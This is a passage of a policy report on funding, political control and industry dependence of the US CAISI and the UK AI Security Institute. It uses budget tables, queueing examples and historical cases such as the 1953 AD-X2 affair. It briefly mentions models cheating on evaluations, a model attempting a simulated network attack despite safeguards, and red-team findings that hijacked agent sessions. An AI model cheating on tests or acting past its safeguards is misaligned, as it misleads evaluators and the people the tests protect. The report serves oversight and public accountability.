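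The money would pay for 34 new posts with an average salary of about $146,000. NIST expects to fill them gradually, so it budgets for only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. Salaries and benefits take $5.1 million of the increase, while research contracts and other outside services take $5.7 million. NIST plans to publish eight reports on leading AI models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. The increase works out to about $4 million per additional report, but this overstates a report's cost because the money would also pay for other research.

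### The rest of NIST

CAISI would grow while the laboratories around it shrank.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Outside projects chosen by Congress, same account | 0.0 | 405.3 | 0.0 | 274.6 |

The figures in the second row show why some headlines about NIST's budget were misleading. NIST's own laboratories got $13.3 million less in 2026 than in 2025, even though its total budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. Congress had earmarked $663 million of the 2026 total for outside research and construction projects. NIST protected AI, cybersecurity and a few other priorities from the laboratory cut and spread it over the rest of its work (NIST, 2026).

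The 2027 request would cut the laboratories by another 14%. Basic measurement research would lose $52.9 million, about a fifth of its budget. Cybersecurity and privacy, which NIST again lists as a protected area, would lose $4.5 million, or 5%. CAISI relies on other parts of NIST for statistics and security expertise, so some of its gain would come from cutting the budgets of people it works with.

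Staff numbers are harder to interpret. NIST's laboratories had 2,675 posts in fiscal 2025 and 2,450 in 2026, a fall of 8%, and more than half of the lost posts were in core measurement work. Yet full-time equivalents, which measure work done over a year, rise from 2,218 to 2,281 in the same document. The 2025 full-time-equivalent figure counts work done, whereas the 2026 figure is a plan, and many of the lost posts may already have been empty. Neither measure shows whether NIST lost the people it most needed. NIST's AI programme gained 12 posts over the same period, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions departures from CAISI.

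By 8 December 2026, more than two months into fiscal 2027, Congress still hadn't settled the budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill on 12 November. Its summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026), lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but no figure for CAISI. A stopgap law was keeping agencies at their current spending levels until 11 December. Marcia Smith's *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (2026) reports that leading House members from both parties proposed another extension on 8 December, while the Senate was preparing a much broader bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027.

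Under a stopgap budget, CAISI can't count on its funding increase unless Congress makes an exception. If the full budget passed in late March, nearly half of the fiscal year would be over before the centre could begin recruiting for most of the 34 posts. The new staff would be unlikely to start testing models before the autumn.

### The British institute

AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it. The yearly increase depends on the period the money covers, but over three years it would be £40 million. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, gives a figure of £360 million, which is more than five times the annual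 budget and so isn't a single year's funding.

Comparisons with CAISI differ because journalists use different figures for its budget. At the exchange rate in that report, £66 million is about $88 million. This is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches the "almost six times" in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Associated Press used $10 million and described CAISI's budget as about one-eighth of the British one. The ratio with that figure is 8.8, and a different exchange rate or rounding probably explains the discrepancy. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff.

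The difference in pay is smaller. The British AI Security Institute's recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, offers most technical staff £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is about $195,000, almost exactly the maximum on the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington. CAISI's planned posts for senior cyberattack specialists would pay $143,913 or $169,279.

The top salary at Britain's institute combines a base of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395. The institute's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so it equals about 15% of the combined amount. The allowance lets the institute pay more than the usual civil service rate without raising base salaries or pension contributions. It still can't match the multimillion-dollar packages that some of its recruits turned down at AI companies. People may accept such a pay cut for a few years, but a testing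 body also needs some of them to stay long enough to explain its past decisions, such as why it rejected a benchmark the year before.

### How a shortage becomes a delay

Suppose a testing body receives 60 requests a year but can complete only 40 assessments. The backlog grows by 20 a year and reaches 40 after two years, so a new request then has to wait a year. At $267,000 each, 40 assessments would cost $10.7 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's appropriation.

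If the body now expands to 60 assessments a year, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink. Each new request still has 40 ahead of it, so the wait settles at eight months. To clear the backlog in two years, the body would need to complete 80 a year, twice its original capacity.

Putting urgent requests first helps only some applicants. Suppose 20 of the 60 annual requests are urgent and the body always does them first. Those 20 hardly wait at all, but the other 40 compete for the remaining 20 places. After two years the backlog is 40, as it would be without the priority rule, but it is all non-urgent requests, and the body clears only 20 of those a year. A new non-urgent request therefore waits two years instead of one.

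Delays arise even when capacity exceeds demand, because requests come in bunches and some assessments take much longer than others. In a standard queueing model, with requests arriving at random, assessments varying widely in length and one team doing them in order, the average wait before work begins is:

wait = (λ / μ) / (μ − λ)

If a testing team can complete 40 requests a year, the average wait is about four weeks when it receives 30 requests and nearly six months when it receives 38. A budget that keeps every tester busy all year therefore leads to long delays whenever several companies release models in the same month.

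A year's wait would inconvenience a maker of shop scales, but an AI company might have replaced its model twice by then. Companies would probably withdraw requests about old models, and the backlog would shrink without anyone having tested those models.

A well-funded body with early access can work much faster. The British institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, according to The Star. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, an advantage that funding alone doesn't provide.

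### Two backlogs at NIST

NIST's National Vulnerability Database is a public catalogue of security flaws in software. Other organisations report each flaw, and NIST's analysts add details such as how severe it is and which products it affects. Security teams use those details to decide what to fix first.

In February 2024, NIST's analysts suddenly slowed their work on newly reported software flaws. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. The security firm VulnCheck counted 12,720 new entries between 12 February and late May, of which NIST hadn't analysed 11,885 (93%). NIST hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September. In November it said that estimate had been too optimistic.

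By March 2025 NIST was working at its old pace again, but submissions had risen by 32% in 2024, so the backlog kept growing. In April it stopped prioritising flaws published before 2018. It analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up with submissions.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported software flaw. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to be using, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software officially classed as critical. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation reporting a flaw has supplied one. This is a sensible way to ration analysts' time, but a hospital that runs specialist software outside those three groups may have to find out for itself which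 versions are unsafe.

The other backlog is in the government's review of cryptographic modules, described earlier. NIST began accepting modules under its new standard, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020. Vendors also rushed to submit products under the old standard before it closed to new entries in 2022. In 2024 and 2025, vendors commonly reported waiting more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory finished its work.

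In 2024 NIST simplified the review by introducing interim validations for some of the reports that had waited longest. Reviewers make a lighter check, and the certificate lasts two years instead of five. Products reach buyers sooner, but some vendors will have to return for another certificate, so part of the work is only postponed. NIST had also set 21 September 2026 for moving certificates under the old standard to a historical list, which gave vendors a reason to want new ones before then.

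A lighter review is safer for encryption modules than it would be for AI, because software has already checked the module's outputs against the correct answers and the protection doesn't depend only on how closely a reviewer reads the report. In an AI evaluation, the obvious way to save staff time is to read fewer transcripts, but testers find cheating, refusals and broken tasks by reading them.

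### Larger budgets and shared tests

The simplest remedy is a larger appropriation, and the planned increase would bring CAISI close to IFP's limited version. A House bill to establish the centre in law would authorise up to $20 million, which is less than the administration requested, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. IFP suggests faster routes, though none is a reliable way to pay permanent staff. Commerce officials could move money within NIST or draw on a departmental fund for one-off costs, and other agencies could pay CAISI to test models for them.

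Countries could save money by sharing tests. If Britain and the United States each need a 200-task benchmark that costs $400,000 to write, splitting the cost of one saves each $200,000. They save more if one country runs the test and the other accepts the result, because staff time is the larger cost. CAISI and the British institute have worked together on Kimi K3. NIST (2026) also describes agreements that let CAISI exchange benchmarks and results with outside testers. CAISI leads a task force that brings in experts from the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies, so it doesn't have to hire its own specialist for every kind of weapon.

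When countries share tests, one partner's mistakes and interruptions affect the other. If the British institute's benchmark has a faulty scoring rule, the American result will have the same fault, and two governments will seem to have confirmed the finding. When the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months in 2026, a partner with no tests of its own would have had to wait too. Secrecy also limits the savings, since a country may not want to show an ally its classified tasks, and a company may not allow a tester to pass on its model. The best compromise is probably to share the cost of writing most tasks, while each country keeps a few of its own and repeats a sample of the runs.

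### Automation

Automation has already made testing cheaper. AISI's optstop tool stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the computing where uncertainty is still high. Another AISI tool, Transect, helps people follow what an agent did and decide which parts of a transcript to check. Other testers can use both tools free of charge.

These tools can't remove the need for expert judgement. According to IFP, evaluators have to search hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether the model failed because of a flawed question or solved a task by brute force. A language model can do a first search, but staff still have to read some transcripts, as with the searches for cheating. Automated testing may also produce results faster than staff can review them. In the queueing example, doubling the number of runs per week wouldn't shorten the wait if the same five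 specialists still had to approve every report.

### Fees paid by companies

American drug regulation is the best-known test of whether company fees can shorten waiting times. In the late 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically took more than two years to approve a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay fees, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers and agreed to meet deadlines. By the late 1990s, the typical approval time had fallen to about a year. The agency now aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review, and on priority ones within six. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application that included clinical data was about $4.7 million.

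The effect on safety is less clear. In 2002 Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, found that 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after it. The difference is small and based on few withdrawals. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA analysts disputed the data and the finding. If the finding is right, the deadlines are a more likely cause than the fees, because they gave reviewers a reason to hurry.

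For the law's first ten years, the agency could spend the fees on reviewing drugs before approval but not on monitoring them afterwards. An AI testing body with the same restriction would have plenty of staff to test new models but too few to check what happens when users find a way round the safeguards.

CAISI couldn't copy this system directly. A drug company pays because it can't sell a new drug without approval, but an AI company can release its model without going to CAISI. A large fee for a voluntary test would give companies another reason to stay away. A compulsory charge on the largest developers, whether or not they ask for a test, would avoid this problem but would need an Act of Congress. The drug law has one safeguard that would be worth copying. The agency can use the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's appropriation above a set level. Without such a rule, Congress could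 cut CAISI's appropriation by a dollar for every dollar of fees it collected, leaving CAISI with no extra money to shorten the queue.

### Money without authority

More money for CAISI might not change much, because no federal agency or AI company has a legal duty to listen to it. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's export controls took the model offline in June 2026, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

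The British institute is evidence against the strongest version of this view, because companies fix flaws it finds even though it can't order them to do anything either. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies didn't list. The British institute's money probably helped, because a company has more reason to cooperate with testers who can find problems its own staff have missed. But the institute's close links to the prime minister's office and the intelligence agencies, which funding can't provide, could also explain the difference.

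The importance of a testing body's authority also depends on what the test is for. A developer that wants to repair its safeguards will welcome a good test even from a body with no legal powers, so a larger budget would help almost immediately. But a developer that wants to release a risky model can ignore the test, however good it is. In the invented case, an extra $267,000 would give the health ministry a better estimate than 12, but it wouldn't make the company add the safeguards its own policy calls for at 20.

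## Political control over testing and publication

A government can influence a testing body without touching its budget. It has at least five other levers:

- appointments: choosing and removing the director;
- mandate and vocabulary: telling staff what to study and what to call it;
- reporting lines: deciding whom the staff answer to;
- publication: deciding which findings come out, and when;
- transfer of work: giving a task to another organisation.

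The best-known American example dates from 1953 and concerns a packet of salts for car batteries.

### The battery additive AD-X2

As a lead-acid battery runs down, fine crystals of lead sulphate form on its plates, and charging converts them back. If the battery is left uncharged for too long, the crystals grow large and hard, and the battery will barely take a charge. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a Californian entrepreneur, began selling a powder called AD-X2 as a remedy. Martin (2025), a historian of science, describes how Ritchie promoted the powder with an endorsement from a retired Berkeley chemistry professor and a thick stack of letters from satisfied customers.

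The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, had tested battery additives since 1919 and never found one that helped. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, AD-X2 was mainly sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate, the usual ingredients of such products. A fair test compares treated and untreated batteries that start in the same condition and get the same charging. Since two batteries are rarely in exactly the same condition, testers have to compare large groups statistically. The Bureau tested AD-X2 repeatedly, once together with Ritchie, and found no measurable effect.

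The satisfied customers may have been right that their batteries improved. Ritchie instructed them to clean the battery's posts, top up the liquid and charge it slowly, which can revive a weak battery without any powder. Few customers would have given an untreated battery the same care for comparison.

In February 1953 the Post Office issued a fraud order, based on the Bureau's tests, that barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Sinclair Weeks, the new commerce secretary, supported Ritchie. Weeks had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He got the Post Office to suspend the order, and in late March one of his assistant secretaries asked the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign.

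Weeks said the Bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". Physics Today reported that he also cited field tests by a private company in New Jersey and further tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But Weeks and his associates reportedly told journalists they would have asked Astin to resign even without the AD-X2 dispute, so it may not have been the only reason.

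Scientific societies began organising a protest on the day the news broke. Nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, which NIST says would have doomed several programmes of national and military importance. The Bureau's Visiting Committee, the forerunner of the VCAT, demanded Astin's reinstatement, although Martin found that its members had at first considered using the row to get a director they preferred. On 17 April Weeks agreed to keep Astin while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Bureau's work. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024) reports that two weeks later the council of the American Physical Society declared that scientists must investigate "without shading" their conclusions under political pressure.

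Astin had less success with politicians. At Senate hearings in June, the committee's Republican chairman, Edward Thye, kept asking why experienced businesspeople would go on buying a useless powder. Astin replied that laboratory tests could reveal more about the additive because they could control conditions that vary in the field. He declined to guess at the customers' reasons because that would have taken market research. The committee's final report treated AD-X2's effectiveness as unresolved.

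The Academy's committee called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). Weeks had at first kept Astin on for only a few months, but he then announced that Astin would stay as "a member of my team", Time reported. Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

Around the time of the Academy's verdict, however, the Post Office dropped its fraud order for good. It said it couldn't prove that Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone, and cited the Senate committee's view that the question was still open. The Bureau had kept its director and its findings, but Ritchie could go on selling the powder. Martin concludes that the scientists won because they organised well, not because they had convinced the government about batteries.

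The Commerce Department also had some control over publication. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated the day before Weeks backed down, carries a notice that only the department could release it to the public. NIST's history lists the affair as one cause of the transfer of 2,000 Bureau staff to new military laboratories.

### New instructions and short-lived directors

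*Wired* reported in August 2025 that NIST had held back several AI documents at the end of the Biden administration for fear of clashing with the incoming one. One described an October 2024 exercise in which outside teams found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. This was the first known gap in NIST's AI publications, and it didn't require an order from anyone. Staff or managers who expect trouble may withhold a report before any politician has read it, and outsiders will find it hard to tell who was responsible.

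According to *Wired*, NIST revised its agreement with the AI Safety Institute's outside research partners in March 2025. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A government is entitled to set such priorities, but they affect what testers find, as the National Fair Housing Alliance pointed out in its comments on NIST's testing guide.

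In July, a month after the institute became CAISI, the administration's AI Action Plan gave it the new task of evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and publishing the results "as appropriate". More than a year later, the order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Of these changes, this one matters least for testing because it renamed the subject without changing the tests.

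Control over appointments has been easier to see. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became CAISI's director. Transformer reported that the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic was part of the reason. One could also reasonably object to a director who had recently worked for a company that the centre tests, but the administration could have raised that before the appointment.

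The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason for his resignation. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that press reports indicated the White House had ousted both directors. The evidence for this is good in Burns's case but thin in Fall's. NIST's head was still running the centre as acting director in November.

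### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models, moved some of the most sensitive testing away from CAISI. It put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the classified benchmarks for cyber abilities and gave NIST's director only a consulting role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June, reports that some officials thought the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

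There is a good case for classifying some of these tests. A realistic cyber task may depend on an unpatched software flaw, and a detailed account of how a model exploited it would help attackers. The NSA also has experience with real intrusions, which a measurement laboratory lacks.

But classification also keeps most outside experts from finding a benchmark's faults, and the agencies that built the test would largely decide who gets clearance to look for them. In 2006, NIST similarly had to take the NSA's word for how the agency had generated the constants for Dual_EC_DRBG.

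The three agencies could keep the tasks secret and still publish their number, the abilities they cover, the margin of error and a statement from cleared outside reviewers. There is little sign of such openness so far. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August.

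More of the work may now move to new bodies. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. That would move some standard-setting out of government.

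### What stopped in June and what continued

The *Journal* also reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

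ABC News's statement in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) six days later. NIST also lists an entry on GLM-5.3, a model released on 14 August.

*Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP about Khanna's letter, complains that CAISI has stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report is consistent with that complaint, because it has sections on general abilities, cyberattacks, security and safeguards but none on censorship.

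| Type of publication | After the reported order of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | Continued, with at least two in July |
| Findings on censorship in those models | No section in the GLM-5.2 report |
| Scores of American models, for comparison | Named in the GLM-5.2 report, but only as unnamed averages in the text on Kimi K3 |
| Separate reports on American models | None on NIST's list |
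| Guidance on how to test | Continued, including the November draft on uplift |

The pause may have done more to prevent future reports on American models than to end a regular series. Before June, the only standalone test of an American model on NIST's list was one conducted jointly with the British institute during the Biden years. But the list is incomplete. It omits, for example, CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

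Nobody has published the June order, so its exact scope is unknown. It may have covered only American models, or officials may have allowed exceptions for Chinese ones. The missing censorship findings are harder to explain, since the administration had requested them in its Action Plan. The report doesn't show whether CAISI skipped those tests on GLM-5.2 or ran them and withheld the results.

### Security, influence and independence

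The reported reason for the pause was concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a serious reason to withhold details, because a report on an unreleased model might reveal a way around its safeguards before the developer had blocked it.

It is a weaker reason for withholding scores, and it fits poorly with what CAISI later published. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gave Mythos Preview a score of 57.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 disclosed that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Its developer, Moonshot AI, was about to let anyone download the model. If such reports help attackers choose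 a tool, a report on a freely available model probably helps them more than a report on a model whose developer can still block them.

Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the administration's efforts to protect infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the two officials to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help American researchers improve their own tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

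In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Formally, the centre remains part of NIST. Critics quoted in the report, which ABC News carried, worry that the government could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect that closeness to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

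The second view has some support. CAISI had little influence in June, when the government took Anthropic's models offline, and Transformer describes that decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president. A testing body that can reach those people has a better chance of getting its results discussed. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes findings about leading models.

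But Britain mostly tests models made by foreign companies. CAISI tests American companies' products, which the administration wants to see dominate the world market, so a bad result is more awkward for the White House than for Downing Street. Because the arrangement is informal, there is also no public rule about what the White House office may ask for. It could reasonably ask to see results early but not to reword them, and outsiders couldn't tell which it had done.

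### Whether anyone has changed a result

There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI score, but the evidence of political control is much stronger. The removal of Burns, the transfer of cyber benchmarking and the new instructions are well documented, while reports of the June pause and the informal reporting line come from anonymous sources.

The scores published in July don't look adjusted to favor American companies. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. On one mathematics benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%, above Claude Opus 4.8 at 95.7% and Mythos Preview at 95.0%, although the margins of error overlap. This is only weak reassurance, since a censor would care more about a dangerous result than a mathematics score.

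Outsiders can infer little from small discrepancies in published assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the GLM-5.2 assessment and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment a week later, which a different set-up could easily explain. The GLM-5.2 report is also dated 8 July but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it after CAISI had finished the assessment. The edit was probably routine. A public version log with a reason for each change would let readers check.

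Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, outsiders with enough computing power can rerun public tests on it, such as ExploitBench. They can't repeat tests whose tasks CAISI keeps private, including its tests of the model's safeguards. If the score of an unreleased American model were doctored, the only organizations able to challenge it might be the developer, which may be happy with the score, and the British institute, if it has tested the same version.

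A government can also change what the public learns without altering any test results. In late 1945 the Bureau's director, Edward Condon, wrote a letter correcting magazine articles that had praised a waterproofing paint called Aquella. The letter explained that the paint had proved no more effective than other products. More than 20,000 people asked about it and received copies. Georgia's governor complained on behalf of would-be distributors, and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace retracted the letter. The Bureau then sent people a summary of the test results instead, without its plain statement of what they meant.

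### Protections in law

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* would give CAISI a basis in statute. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, but the full House does not appear to have voted on it as of early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the bill's supporters from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Roll Call reports that the bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, and that Representative Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have removed the cap. These limits also affect the centre's independence, because other agencies can more easily take over its work if it is too small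 to do it.

A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or rewrite its purpose, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the director or the reports. Congress established the Bureau of Standards by law in 1901, and Weeks still forced Astin out. "The Bureau of Standards is, I think, my responsibility", Weeks said. A modern secretary could say the same about CAISI unless the law limited the secretary's power over it.

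A fixed term for the director would be one such limit, but only if the law also restricted the grounds for dismissal and the courts upheld the restriction. In August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, hours after a weak jobs report and more than two years before her four-year term ended. A fixed term on its own mainly draws more attention to a dismissal, which has some value because the protests of 1953 began with a conspicuous dismissal.

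Scientific integrity rules forbid officials to suppress or distort research for political reasons, but someone has to enforce them. In 2019 the weather agency NOAA, which is also part of the Commerce Department, contradicted its own forecasters by issuing a statement in support of Trump's mistaken claim about a hurricane's threat to Alabama. An outside panel found that the acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the agency's integrity policy. Jacobs kept the job, and Trump later nominated him to lead the agency permanently. Under an executive order of May 2025, a political appointee in each agency oversees such complaints, which is a poor arrangement when they concern political interference.

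One argument for moving CAISI out of NIST is that NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote business. The bill calls for a study of such a move. Transformer reports that lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War departments. Energy has secure facilities and experience with weapons, but any of these departments would have a secretary with political aims, and the War Department would probably classify more of CAISI's work.

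Gaylord Harnwell, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a more radical answer in 1953, writing that the government should make the Bureau an independent agency if the Commerce Department exposed it to commercial pressure. Independence would remove one layer of control over CAISI, though the president would probably still choose its head. It would also cut the centre off from NIST's statisticians and security specialists.

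CAISI's staff can't count on the threat of mass resignation that saved Astin. The Bureau had hundreds of employees whose departure would have damaged military programmes. CAISI is tiny, and its experts could find better-paid jobs within weeks. If they resigned together, they might speed up the transfer of its work to the intelligence agencies.

A legal duty to publish would most directly address the June pause. Other fields have two good models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics releases its jobs figures on dates announced in advance, so the numbers that angered Trump in 2025 were already public when he fired McEntarfer. The 1977 law that created the Energy Department lets the head of its statistics office publish technical reports without anyone else approving their substance.

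Such a law could require a public notice when CAISI begins an evaluation and a summary within, say, 60 days of its end. An official who wanted to withhold a passage for security reasons would have to explain why to Congress in writing, and the summary would have to show that a passage had been withheld. Without the notice at the start, the government could avoid publishing unwelcome results by claiming that the evaluation was unfinished.

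In the invented case, the health official would at least know that a government test of the model existed and could ask for a confidential briefing. But American companies give CAISI access to their unreleased models voluntarily, and some would stop if a strict duty meant that bad results had to be published.

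## Dependence on the companies being tested

CAISI and UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. That gives both a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company never threatens them. Testers also rely on developers for technical knowledge, experienced staff and sometimes money, and developers' employees help write the standards. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have relied on companies in similar ways for decades, and two of their failures are well documented.

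### Access by agreement

CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST said these gave the centre access to major new models before and after release, but it doesn't appear to have published their full text. The centre also has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about those three in May 2026 without explanation. Outsiders therefore can't check how early CAISI gets a model, which version it gets, or whether the company can ask for changes to a report.

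Companies can set strict conditions for sharing information. In 2025, OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR sensitive information about GPT-5 on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve METR's report. METR told its readers about this condition, but the public might never learn that a government report was subject to the same one.

The White House's framework for testing models before release is even less open. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. The companies being tested can therefore read rules that their customers can't see. Some competitors were unhappy about this, according to the headline of Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

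Companies also control how much time is available for testing. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. The laboratory in the invented case needed six weeks to prepare its set-up and read the transcripts, so it couldn't finish in 30 days unless most of the work was ready beforehand.

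Making the tests compulsory wouldn't necessarily solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway, so CAISI could have the legal right to test a model but too few staff to do so in time.

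Voluntary access has produced useful results. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, and that an attacker who combined them with another weakness could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. No public evidence shows that a company has threatened to cut off either institute over a bad result. But a tester that fears losing access may soften a report without being threatened, which would leave no evidence either.

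### Knowledge and staff

A developer knows how it trained a model, which prompts get the best results and where the safeguards are weakest. Outsiders can discover some of this by experiment, but this takes time they may not have.

Companies also depend on the government. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists US government resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction, and secure computing. A developer that wants to know whether its model would really help someone build a nuclear weapon needs people with security clearances. This gives public testers bargaining power, which they should use to ask for early access and freedom to publish.

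Many people who know how to test leading models learned it at the companies that make them. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer names as CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the American centre's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

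A ban on hiring from AI companies would deprive testing bodies of some of their best staff. The prospect of a job at a developer may also be a bigger problem than a past job there. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Testing bodies could require new staff to sell their shares and stay away from tests of their former employer for a year or two. They could also bar anyone negotiating a job with a developer from testing its models. In a team as small as CAISI, though, a few exclusions could leave nobody with the right skills.

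### Seats on the European committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the members of JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, in January 2025. It found that 55% of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, and only about one in ten came from civil society.

These figures make the companies' formal power look greater than it is, because national standards bodies cast the votes on European standards. But the committee's experts write the text, and in a technical document the choice of a definition or test method can matter more than the final vote. CEN and CENELEC can also publish some standards without a formal vote under a shortcut they introduced in October 2025, which makes drafting more important.

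Membership also costs money. A large company can pay an employee to attend meetings for several years, while a university researcher or a patients' group usually can't spare the time. The EU pays a few organisations to take part on behalf of consumers, workers and small businesses, but these organisations have no vote.

Company engineers belong on a standards committee like JTC 21 because they know which requirements developers could meet. But their employers benefit from requirements they already meet. JTC 21 could publish each member's employer and funders, along with who proposed each major change. The public could then see whether a company wrote a test that its own product must pass.

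### FrontierMath

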